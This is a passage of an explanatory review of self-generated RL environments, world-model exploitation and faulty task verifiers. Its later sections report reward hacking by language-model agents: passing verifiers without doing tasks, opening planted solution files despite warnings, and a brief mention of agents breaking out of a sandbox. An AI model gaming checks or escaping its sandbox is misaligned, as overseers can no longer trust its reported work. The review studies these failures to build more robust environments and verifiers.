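| Level | Success without hint | Success with hint | Hint-based regret | True regret | SPADE's full reward |
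|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never yet solved | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Learnability and "best seen minus average" both fail on the last two levels, while hint-based regret gets them roughly right. But hint-based regret depends on the quality of the hint. If the hint for the never-solved maze were useless, the maze would look impossible.

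Liu and colleagues prove that if neither role can gain by changing its behaviour, then even without hints the student does as well as possible on every valid environment. The proof assumes that a hint always lets the student reach the best achievable return, and that the student can learn to do the same without it. The first assumption failed in practice for the two smaller models. Their measured regret was below zero for long stretches of training, so the hints often didn't help or even misled the student.

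The reward used in the experiments also includes a difficulty target, which carries 60% of the weight and is fully met when the student succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time. Hint-based regret carries the other 40%, and a gap of 0.15 is apparently enough to earn all of it. The table's last column applies these settings to the five levels. The coin-flip level now earns more than the never-solved maze, as it would under learnability. SPADE is therefore closer to choosing levels of medium difficulty than its theory suggests.

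### How a designer can game its reward

Hint-based regret gives the designer no reason to write impossible or trivial games, but the designer can still get high regret from games that depend on information found only in the hint. Suppose a game asks for a four-digit code and nothing in the game reveals it. The student almost always fails without a hint and succeeds if the hint explains how the program derives the code. Regret is close to 1, yet the student has learned nothing it could use elsewhere. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each environment's hint is fixed, which rules out a designer that chooses hints strategically.

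The difficulty target limits this exploit, since the full reward requires the student to succeed about half the time. But some published examples come close to the exploit. In one game, the student's average return rose from 0 to 1 with a hint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this hint gave away the right pattern of actions almost completely.

They also report that the share of physics games whose opening text states the relevant formula fell from 25% to 5% during training. They see this as a sign that the designer learned to write harder games. That may be true, but the designer could also raise its reward by moving the formula from the game into the hint, even if the game taught the student nothing more.

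Liu and colleagues' instructions for generating tool-use tasks list more ordinary faults. For example, a task might count as complete when the shop has at least five monitors in stock, although it starts with eight, so the student passes without doing anything. SPADE has a language model screen each tool-use task for conditions that are impossible or already met. The games go through only the brief test run, which can't detect wrong rules in a playable game.

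### What SPADE gained

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on games and tested them on eight benchmarks. Two benchmarks cover competition mathematics, one covers science questions, one covers programming, and four contain puzzles from Reasoning Gym. They compared SPADE with two collections that stay fixed during training. The first has games that the same Qwen3 model wrote beforehand. The second, RLVE, has 400 environments that researchers wrote by hand, whose difficulty adapts to the student. The table gives average scores.

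| Model | No training | Games written beforehand | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30B-A3B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE had the best average score at every model size. RLVE did better than SPADE in competition mathematics on the two smaller models, but on the largest it lowered those scores below the untrained model's. This partly explains SPADE's bigger lead on the largest model.

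Most of the improvement was on the puzzles. For the largest model, the four puzzle scores rose by 13.2 points on average and the other four by 2.9. The puzzles come from hand-written generators and resemble the training games more than the other tests do. The gains on the other tests are still evidence of transfer, since training on text games raised the science score from 70.4 to 75.8 and the programming score from 43.2 to 47.3.

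To find out which parts of SPADE mattered, the researchers removed some of them and retrained the largest model:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Designer reward based on how far the student's success on a game is from its recent average for that skill | 55.9 |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
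| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

The designer gets variety from the documents, which are 15,000 texts about mathematics and science. By one measure of diversity, 100 of its games are about as varied as 68 fully distinct ones. Without the documents the figure was 4, and at one point the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues cite similar work by Ivison (2026), who found that models learned to exploit explicit rewards for diversity, and that outside documents worked for longer.

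The memory holds up to 200 earlier games with their regret scores. The designer can vary the games that proved difficult, much as ACCEL edits mazes.

The worst version in the table scored almost ten points below the untrained model, so badly chosen games can do harm. But that version lacks both designer training and memory, and no version removes only the training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. The comparison of designer rewards doesn't isolate the effect of the hints either, because only the full reward includes the difficulty target. The researchers also picked each version's best checkpoint by its score on the same eight tests, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

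For tool use, SPADE raised the largest model's score from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench, and from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of multi-step tasks. The evidence that adaptation caused these gains is weaker than for the games, because Liu and colleagues compare the results with scores other teams published for their own methods. Those teams used different training data and, in some cases, different versions of the tests.

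### Searching the settings of an existing generator

A designer that writes new programs can produce broken ones. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) avoid this risk by searching the settings of human-written generators. One of their tasks is Countdown, where the student combines given numbers to reach a target. Its settings include how many numbers there are, how large they can be and which operations are allowed. Every combination of settings can produce any number of problems, and code checks the answers.

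The settings don't form a simple scale of difficulty, since six small numbers might be easier than four large ones. Frontier Learning therefore measures difficulty by how the student does. For a problem that the student attempts n times and solves s times,

regret = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s = 0

With eight attempts, one success gives a regret of 0.875, four give 0.5, and eight give 0. This is the "best seen minus average" score from the earlier table, so it also gives zero to a problem the student could learn but has never solved. That matters less under GRPO, which gets no learning signal from such a problem anyway. The score needs no extra attempts, whereas SPADE has to replay each game with a hint.

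Like ACCEL, the algorithm stores promising settings, favours those with high estimated regret and makes small changes to them, most often where the student sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It also tries random new settings.

After 200 training steps on Countdown, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with Frontier Learning reached 50.9% accuracy, against 44.7% with the best alternative. On Dice, which asks for exact probabilities when rolling several dice, the alternatives stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps and ended at 33.3% or less, while Frontier Learning was still improving and reached 71.8% after 500 steps.

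Small changes to stored settings account for most of this. Prioritising by regret gave 62.5% when combined with small changes, compared with 33.5% when combined with random new settings. Random search can find very hard settings, but the student can't learn from them yet. It is more likely to learn from a small change to a problem it has half learned.

These comparisons are cleaner than SPADE's because all the methods use the same generator and the scores are averages over four runs. The claim is also narrower, because Faro and colleagues tested each model on new settings of the task it had practised. The results don't show that learning about dice makes a model better at other tasks.

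### How far the gains carry over

The strongest transfer results come from tests that resemble the training environments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for tool use, where the largest model improved most on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks are most like the generated ones. The designer saw no tasks from the tests, but its instructions describe similar ones. They include one variant with a request that none of the ordinary tools can fulfil and another that leaves out a value the agent has to look up. These resemble BFCL's categories for missing functions and missing parameters. The gains show that a model can learn a type of task from invented examples, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle work that its designers didn't anticipate.

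SPADE improved on the untrained model by 5.2 points for the smallest model, 5.7 for the middle one and 8.1 for the largest. The gain grew with model size, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than size. Only the middle one reasons at length before it answers, and the largest uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Agent World Model's gain on BFCLv3 didn't grow steadily with size. It was 9.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 12.1 for the 8-billion one and 8.9 for the 14-billion one.

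More environments seem to help, at least up to several hundred. Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model on 10, 100 and 526 environments. Its performance dropped severely with 10 and improved with each increase, probably for the same reason as in CoinRun. A full training run draws about 6,100 tasks. Ten environments contain at most 100 tasks, so a run of that length would use each one at least 60 times on average, compared with fewer than two times for the full set of 3,315 tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks, and it didn't test whether gains would continue to 5,000 or 50,000 environments.

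Variety can matter even when the number of games stays the same. SPADE lost more than half of its gain with two skills instead of six, though the rest of the training was unchanged.

### Does the designer's knowledge set a ceiling?

A language model can't write an environment about something it knows nothing about. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes environments to train much smaller models, so it knows far more than they do. Some of the benefit may come from GPT-5's knowledge of how software works, in which case the method would help less when training a model as capable as GPT-5.

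SPADE is a better test, since each model designs for itself. The model still gets outside information from documents, and most of the gain disappeared without them. The games that GPT-5.5 wrote beforehand were also grounded in documents, but they led to a lower score than the games written by the much weaker Qwen3 model. Adapting to the student may therefore matter more than how much the designer knows, though GPT-5.5 also had no memory of earlier games.

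A designer doesn't have to be able to solve the problems it writes, so a model can set itself problems beyond its current ability. For example, a short program can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which are easy to check but very hard to find. Such problems are useful only if the student sometimes solves them, though, and designers still struggle to get the difficulty right. Even late in SPADE's training, the student succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time on only about a third of the games.

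Liu and colleagues accept that a designer can't create environments more complex than its underlying model can express. In their longest runs, which lasted 400 rounds, full SPADE was still strong at the end, while the versions without documents or memory peaked near round 111 and then declined. This is evidence that adaptation delays the point where training stops helping, but 400 rounds are too few to show that a model could keep improving indefinitely on environments it writes for itself.

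## How agents exploit flaws in a simulator

Programmers and language models leave bugs in the environments they write, and world models make wrong predictions. Few of these flaws would matter if agents ran into them only occasionally, but reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the simulated return, so an agent that has gained reward by exploiting a flaw once is likely to do so again.

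### Why training selects for errors

Even random errors in a simulator can determine which policy is selected. Suppose 1,000 policies would each succeed half the time in the real world. A simulator estimates each policy's success rate with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a researcher keeps the policy with the highest estimate. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the selected policy appears to succeed about 82% of the time when its real success rate is 50%.

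The whole error came from choosing the policy that scored highest in the simulator, since the simulator was not biased towards any policy. The error grows as more policies are searched. The highest score would be about 0.65 among 10 policies and about 0.99 among a million.

Training in an imperfect simulator can work because real policies differ in quality. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner scores about 0.96 and has a true value of about 0.73, so half of its apparent advantage is real. If the true values vary by only 0.02, less than 4% of the advantage is real. Some agents first improve in a flawed simulator and then stop improving or get worse, possibly because most of the gains left after the easy improvements exist only in the simulator.

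A simulator's errors are easier to exploit than random noise because they recur in every episode. If the code that checks for walls has a bug, the training algorithm can refine the behaviour that uses it over many episodes.

### How a small error grows over many steps

The *simulation lemma*, a result from 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated return can be from its real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out its conditions and improve it. The simulator and the real environment must have the same states and actions, and rewards must lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the simulator may misplace at most a share δ of the probability of what happens next. If a robot really drops a cup once in 1,000 steps and the simulated robot never does, the simulator misplaces 0.001 of the probability. When the simulator also gets the rewards right,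 the lemma is

|real return − simulated return| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the difference can be as large as 9.9. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so an error of 0.1 percentage points per step can change the return by almost 10% of its maximum.

The original lemma overstates the error, because it lets the simulator misplace the same probability again at every step. The overstatement is small in this example but becomes very large as the discount factor approaches 1. Lobel and Parr's corrected limit is

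1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which gives about 9.0 instead of 9.9. They also show that the error can really get this large. In the cup example, suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step it holds the cup and nothing after dropping it. The simulated robot collects 100 points and the real one about 91. The next table uses the corrected limit and keeps δ at 0.001. For its last row, the original lemma would allow an error of 999.

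| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Largest error | Share of highest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The simulator may overrate the policy that training picks and underrate the one that is actually best, so choosing a policy can double the loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chosen policy could therefore be about 18 points worse in reality than the best one.

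The hardest condition to meet is the limit on errors in *every* state. Researchers usually measure a world model's accuracy only on recorded situations. During training, a policy can reach situations where the model has no data and its errors may be far larger than δ, in which case the lemma no longer applies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a flawed simulator can still rank policies correctly. It considers environments with a finite number of states and actions, and policies whose probabilities can vary continuously. Unless the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or gives them all the same value, there are two policies where the worse one scores higher in the simulator. This holds even among policies that are close to the best. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the simulated return and lowers the real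 one, the policies before and after it are such a pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings agree.

The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the mistake would be large. The same paper therefore derives a condition that rules out serious reversals, where the two policies differ by more than ε in the simulator and by more than ε the other way round in reality. These can't occur if

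1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 1, it has to stay below about 32 steps, and doubling this limit requires a simulator four times as accurate. Like the lemma, the condition assumes that the error is at most δ in every state.

### Bugs in a physics engine

In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The agents could move and lock boxes, ramps and walls, and the hiders had a head start. Dharna and colleagues recount how the agents found one loophole after another.

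The first version of the playground had no edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, so the seekers never saw them and the hiders always won. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

The agents then developed the kind of strategy the researchers had hoped for. The hiders barricaded themselves in with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, jump onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground. The hiders exploited a flaw in how the engine handled contact by pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to force it through the outer wall, which left the seekers without a ramp.

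These tricks are obvious in a replay but not in the rewards. Seekers earn their reward for finding hiders, and box surfing is an effective way to find them. The penalty for leaving the playground didn't discourage box surfing, because it addressed a different flaw.

### A gap between the game and the training code

Agents can also exploit the connection between an existing game and the code that researchers add for training. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, released in 2019, uses battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. In early experiments the rewards rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. They then looked at the agents' behaviour and found that the units were running out of the area where the agents could control them.

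Outside that area, StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and played well enough to win. Leaving the area was much easier to learn than coordinating an attack. The researchers fixed this by changing the code at the boundary so the built-in player could no longer take over. A penalty for leaving, which Dharna and colleagues mention as another option, would have discouraged the exploit but left it available.

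The built-in player is a normal part of StarCraft II, and it became a flaw only when combined with training code that credited the agents with its victories. Neither the game nor the learning algorithm had to malfunction for this to happen.

### Prediction errors in learned simulators

The best-known exploit of a world model comes from 2018 work by Ha and Schmidhuber. They trained one network to compress frames of the shooting game Doom and another to predict what would follow, then trained a small policy entirely on the predictions. The player had to survive monsters that threw fireballs. In the first experiments, the policy found ways of moving that kept the predicted monsters from firing at all. Even when a fireball had started to form, the right movement made it disappear, which doesn't happen in the real game.

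The policy also had access to the prediction network's internal state, which made it easier to find movements that steered the predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy tends to fail in the real game because it reaches situations far from the training data, where the predictions are wrong. To prevent this, they made the predictions more random, so that no movement could reliably stop a fireball.

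World models have improved greatly since then, but the problem has persisted. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, using a video world model based on recordings of the real robot. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the box teleport into the hand. In another attempt, the hand stayed at a distance and an invisible force pulled the box towards it.

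To correct this, Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, added the recordings to the world model's training data, and retrained it. They did this seven times. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. Their before-and-after comparison uses generated videos, not success rates, so it shows that the two visible exploits went away but not how much the corrections improved the robot's performance.

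*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measured the effect of such exploits in a battle game with ten heroes. When the researchers trained a policy further inside a world model of the game, its win rate in the real game fell to near zero within a handful of updates at every learning rate they tried, while its results inside the model kept improving. In real games, the policy's kills and deaths fell along with its wins because it was learning to stop fighting. Nothing the researchers measured inside the model showed this.

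The world model was well calibrated on recorded games, but on games played by the new policy it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as actually fell. This is the practical weakness of the every-state condition, since a model that is accurate on its recordings can still be wrong about the behaviour it encourages.

Not every policy trained in a world model collapses. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies to control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, using a world model that predicted video of LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks in a conventional simulator. The success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. In one example, the world model predicts a successful grasp, but the actual attempt fails.

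*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) gives an idea of how much such errors reduce performance. Policies trained in seven world models were tested on two robot tasks in a conventional simulator. All of them improved on their starting success rates of 44% on one task and 55% on the other, but they did not match policies trained directly in the test simulator, which reached 87% and 79%. Some of this gap may come from poor learning signals rather than exploits, because a world model can also be wrong in ways that don't favour the agent.

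Conventional simulators have flaws too. On three of four tasks in *World-Gymnast* (2026), policies trained in a world model succeeded more often on a real robot than policies trained in SIMPLER, a software simulator. A world model can therefore be the better choice even though policies exploit it, particularly when the conventional simulator looks or behaves unlike the real scene.

### Do more environments help?

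A large supply of environments protects against some flaws but not others. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 mazes, and one of them has a hole in a wall. Using the hole raises the return on that maze by 1 point, but the average over all mazes by only 0.0001. An agent that plays a million episodes on randomly chosen mazes will get the flawed maze about 100 times. A habit of pushing against walls would waste time in the other 999,900 episodes, so the agent is unlikely to learn it.

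Now suppose the hole comes from the code that checks for walls, which all the mazes share. The agent can practise the exploit in all of its million episodes and gets the full gain in each maze. Adding mazes doesn't reduce the reward for the exploit, and may make the exploit more robust, because the agent learns to use it in many different layouts.

The selection effect can be split in the same way. Let the standard deviation of the error be 0.08 for the part that varies from level to level and 0.06 for the part all levels share. If a researcher averages each policy's score over m levels, the variance of the remaining error is

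0.06² + 0.08²/m

On a single level, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good policies appears to be worth 0.82, although its true value is 0.5. Its apparent value falls to 0.71 with 10 levels and 0.70 with 100, but even an unlimited number of levels would only reduce it to 0.69.

World models are an extreme case of sharing, because a single network computes every scene. If the network tends to make objects jump into an open hand, this can happen in a canyon, a forest or a warehouse. Environments that language models write as code are less uniform, since each has its own program, and a bug in one online shop needn't appear in the next. But the same language model may repeat a mistake across the environments it writes, such as omitting the check that a customer has enough money.

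Averaging also relies on the agent meeting levels at random. A teacher guided by regret may choose the flawed level more often until the agent has found the hole. If the teacher replays this one maze in 5% of episodes, the agent meets the hole 500 times as often as under random sampling. Researchers can look for such levels by inspecting the ones the teacher replays most, which are far fewer than the full set.

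### Making exploits less reliable

Many exploits depend on exact conditions. The hiders had to push their ramp at a particular angle, and a trick like this might fail if friction and weight changed from one episode to the next. Randomised physics therefore lowers the average reward for such exploits, and it helped OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand work outside simulation. Randomisation probably wouldn't have prevented box surfing, because agents could push themselves through the air at any level of friction. It also makes the task harder, and a policy that has to work across a wide range of conditions may be slower or more cautious than real conditions require.

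Enough randomness in a learned model can similarly make exploits unreliable, but too much can make the simulated task impossible to learn.

Jiang and colleagues used noise differently, adding it to the past frames from which their world model learned to predict the next ones. This prepares the model for its own imperfect frames during a long simulation. The noise helped slightly. Over 512 frames, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video (lower is better) was 73.5 with noise and 77.3 without it. Always including the first real frame among the model's inputs helped much more, as the distance rose to 123.5 when that frame was left out. These figures measure video quality and don't show how well the model resists exploits.

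Researchers can also train several models and reward a policy for doing well in all of them. In the example with 1,000 equal policies, averaging five models with independent errors would lower the winner's apparent value from 0.82 to about 0.64. But using five models takes about five times the computing power, and their errors are rarely independent. Models trained on the same recordings have the same gaps in their data, and may all make the same mistake there.

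### Avoiding states where the model is unreliable

Another approach leaves the model's errors in place and keeps the policy away from them. MOReL, a 2020 method that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes, stops the simulation when it reaches a transition the model is very uncertain about. The policy then enters a state it can't leave, and if that state has a low reward, the policy learns to avoid it. *HaWMPO* (2026) presents a related method for robots, in which a separate model scores how likely the simulated experience is to be false on a continuous scale. Training uses this score to limit the effect of false predictions on the policy.

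Methods like these depend on recognising when a prediction is bad. Amigo and colleagues tested this by having each of two world models predict the same robot episodes several times. If a model's uncertainty is well calibrated, its predictions should differ from each other about as much as they differ from reality. The differences among predictions were 67% as large as the error for the larger model, but only 28% as large for the smaller one. The smaller model was therefore often wrong in the same way each time, and a penalty for uncertainty would have missed many of its mistakes.

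Avoiding unfamiliar states can also limit performance, because a policy that stays close to the recordings may never find a better strategy outside them. This avoidance conflicts directly with teachers that reward novelty.

Shorter simulations leave less time for errors to build up. Jiang and colleagues started some simulations from real frames recorded just before the policy tended to fail, so that the world model didn't have to predict everything leading up to the failure. Average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks was 82.5% with this technique and 79.7% without it. *WoVR+* (2026) lists another recent robot method that branches off short simulations to limit accumulated errors.

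However, a short simulation ends before the agent has seen all the consequences of its actions. A robot that grips a cup badly may not drop it until 50 steps later. The training algorithm has to estimate what would have happened next, and this estimate can be wrong too. Starting in the middle of a task also requires recordings of real states.

### Correcting the model with real experience

The best-supported remedy is to run the trained policy in the real environment and retrain the world model on recordings of what happens. These recordings cover the situations the policy now reaches, where exploits are most likely. AI researchers call this alternation between real and simulated experience *Dyna*.

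Jiang and colleagues tested whether it matters which policy produces the recordings. The trained robot succeeded on 77.5% of tasks with 2,500 recorded attempts from the original policy, and on 82.5% when 1,000 of those were replaced with attempts from the partly trained policy. Increasing the original recordings from 1,500 to 2,500 had added less than 2 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from recording the new behaviour.

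*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that used a flaw much like the one the humanoid exploited. Its world model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. The researchers retrained two world models on the arm's failed attempts, then retrained the arm's planner. On hard tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with the other. False grasps became much rarer in the first model, but the researchers could not say under what conditions exploits would return. In the battle game, retraining the world model on real play raised the win rate by 9.2 percentage points (uncertainty range 3.5 to 14.7).

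New data can also slow the growth of errors within a simulation. *Rollback* (2026) compared predicted and real video over 64 robot episodes. Between the first and last quarter of an episode, the error grew by 90% in a model that stayed fixed and by 38% in one that the researchers updated along with the policy. In another test, they replayed the actions from eight failed episodes five times each in the updated model, and the reward model never classified a replay as a success. This is reassuring about ordinary failures, but it is weaker evidence about exploits, because the recorded actions didn't come from a policy that had been optimising against this model.

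A world model can become better at recognising failure without making the robot that uses it more successful. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies robot world models that predict success even for actions that fail. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of successful attempts as failures, a repaired model recognised 70% of failures late in an episode, up from 53% before the repair. However, the model had been trained on these episodes. Using it to choose the best of several possible actions produced no statistically reliable improvement in the robot's success rate.

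Researchers can also train the policy directly on real experience. *WorldSample* (2026) describes a method that mixes attempts by a real robot with attempts generated by a world model. Policies trained this way succeeded in 82% of trials across five tasks. A method that used only real attempts reached 56%, and two other methods that used world models reached 64% and 69%. The mixture therefore seems to combine the accuracy of real data with the quantity of generated data, although the methods also differ in other ways. On the hardest task, the success rate was only 42%.

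All these corrections require robot time and people to reset objects and label results. The seven rounds for the humanoid added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5, which is manageable for one robot and one task. Thousands of generated worlds would require much more, and imaginary worlds have no real counterpart to record. Deliberately running a policy that exploits simulator flaws is acceptable when the worst outcome is that a robot fails to grasp a box, but not when a mistake could injure someone.

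Amigo and colleagues found some flaws without running a policy. People wore virtual-reality headsets and controlled the robot inside the world model, looking for situations that the model predicted badly. This is safer, but people may not think to try the odd movements that an optimised policy discovers.

### Testing outside the training simulator

A policy that exploits flaws in one simulator will often fail in another, because the second has different flaws. In the example with 1,000 equal policies, testing the winner in an independent simulator would give an estimate of 0.5 on average instead of 0.82. This test takes much less compute than training in two simulators, since only the final policy needs to run in both.

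The second simulator has to be free of the flaws in the first. If two sets of mazes use the same faulty code for walls, both will reward a mouse that walks through walls. Repeated use also weakens the test. If researchers try 1,000 versions of a policy and keep the one that does best in the second simulator, they are also selecting for policies that benefit from that simulator's errors.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers should judge world models mainly by how well policies trained in them perform in the real environment, with a conventional simulator as a baseline. Video quality is a poor substitute because a model that scores well on it may still have drifted into an implausible world after 1,000 steps of interaction. According to the paper, the main obstacle is that researchers still think of evaluation as measuring the quality of a model's output. They also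 need a cheaper way to measure real-world success than testing every policy on a robot.

Even a simple change to the original environment can be a useful test. StarCraft agents that had learned only to run out of the controlled area would have stopped winning if someone had switched off the built-in player.

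## Faulty graders in generated software tasks

When an agent trains in a terminal or an online shop, its reward depends on a verifier, the code or model that decides whether it completed the task. These environments have no physics engine to exploit, but if the verifier wrongly marks a task as complete, the agent still earns the reward, even when the rest of the environment has no bugs.

### How a task decides whether the agent succeeded

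Programming tasks usually come with tests, short programs that run the agent's work and compare the result with the expected one. Terminal tasks use similar checks, for example whether a file exists or a service responds. Tests can accept wrong work when they check only a sign of success. In one task, the verifier checked that a configuration file contained a required setting, and it accepted a file where the agent had written the setting as a comment, which has no effect. Another task asked for a program that diagnoses failing disks, and its verifier accepted one that based its diagnosis on the disks' names.

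If the environment has a database, the verifier can compare the records before and after the attempt, as Agent World Model does. Suppose the agent is asked to cancel one order but cancels all of the customer's orders. A verifier that checks only the requested order would count this as a success.

A language model can judge work that has many correct forms, such as an email. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such a judge is. It introduced 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, shopping and calendars. The researchers labelled 450 attempts by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of two verifiers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted attempts that were correct, and recall is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepted.

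| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that about 30% of attempts were correct and that the language model alone accepted roughly a third of the wrong ones. Gaia2's verifier uses the same language model, but only to compare free text such as the body of a message. Ordinary code checks everything else against a list of the changes the agent should make, including their order and timing. People wrote a list for each task, which is not practical for thousands of generated tasks.

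Strict verifiers can also reject correct work. In Gaia2, an agent fails the task if it sends the right message through a messaging app other than the one listed.

A third kind of error is leaving the solution where the agent can find it. Many programming tasks start from a real project whose developers have already made the change the agent should make. The task's author has to remove every copy of that change, including any in the project's version history. If a copy remains, even a perfect test can't show whether the agent wrote the solution or copied it.

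### How many tasks an agent can cheat on

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections. They told three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass the verifier without doing the task, and didn't show them the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%) and produced 3,632 cheating runs. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of new models, the models cheated successfully on 47 of 89 tasks (53%).

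Passing the verifier doesn't prove that an agent cheated, because it may have solved the task honestly despite its instructions. Another language model therefore examined all 4,848 runs that passed and classified 75% as cheating. The researchers checked the first 49 environments with at least one run classified as cheating and found no honest solutions among those runs. Even if these 49 were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The check also couldn't reveal cheating that the model had classified as honest.

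The number of environments is less certain than the number of runs. The title of *Terminal Wrench*, a dataset that several of the same researchers published in April 2026, gives the same 3,632 runs but 331 environments, which would be 18% of the audited tasks instead of 22%.

These rates measure the share of tasks an agent can cheat on when told to, not how often an agent cheats during ordinary training. They may also be too low, since a fourth model might find a flaw in a task that three models failed to cheat on.

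Many of the tasks had more than one flaw. In a task from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, the agent had to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. The models found three ways to pass: faking the installed software, the running program, or the tool that reports the screen's settings. A repair that blocked only one would have left the other two open.

### How often agents cheat without being asked

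Researchers usually need a person or a language model to read the record of each attempt to measure cheating, and both can miss things. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the flaws themselves. They gave agents text games such as Wordle and a small file system, which might contain a hidden file with the solution, the game's code with a deliberate bug, or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. A program records a cheat whenever the agent opens the hidden file or exploits the bug.

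Twelve language models each played series of three games. On average, they cheated in 17% of the series, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate also varied by type of flaw. The models exploited the planted bug in 35% of series but opened the hidden solution in only 13%, and GPT-5.4 never opened it.

Most models cheated more as the games became harder. Instructions that forbade hacking reduced it but didn't stop it. In Wordle, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again in later games of the same series, which Roth and colleagues call "addictive". A simpler explanation is that once a model has found the solution file, it knows where to look next time.

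*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, by Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), applies the method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers put each task's solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open, and software recorded any access. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9%, and a warning about an information leak lowered it to 5.7%. An instruction not to open files with solutions or tests lowered it to zero.

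Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved differently, in that its rate rose from 47.7% without a warning to 59.8% with the general one. It still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when the instructions named the forbidden folder. The general warning is the most realistic of these conditions, because a designer who knew about a specific flaw would normally fix it.

The cheating rates without a warning are hard to interpret because the folder contained a notice that explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. That is very different from copying a solution after an explicit ban, but the software records both as cheating.

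The method also counts only cheating that uses the planted flaws, so an agent that cheats another way looks honest. Because the planted files are inside the sandbox, the results can't show how likely an agent is to break out of the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### What happens when an agent trains on faulty tasks

A small error rate in a verifier can have a large effect on training, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt and 2% of wrong ones. If the agent solves half of its tasks honestly, about 2% of its rewards are undeserved. If it solves 1% honestly, undeserved rewards outnumber deserved ones by about two to one.

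The training algorithm can amplify this. *Maco-RL*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses a relative of GRPO that reinforces each attempt according to its *advantage*:

advantage = reward of this attempt − average reward of the other attempts

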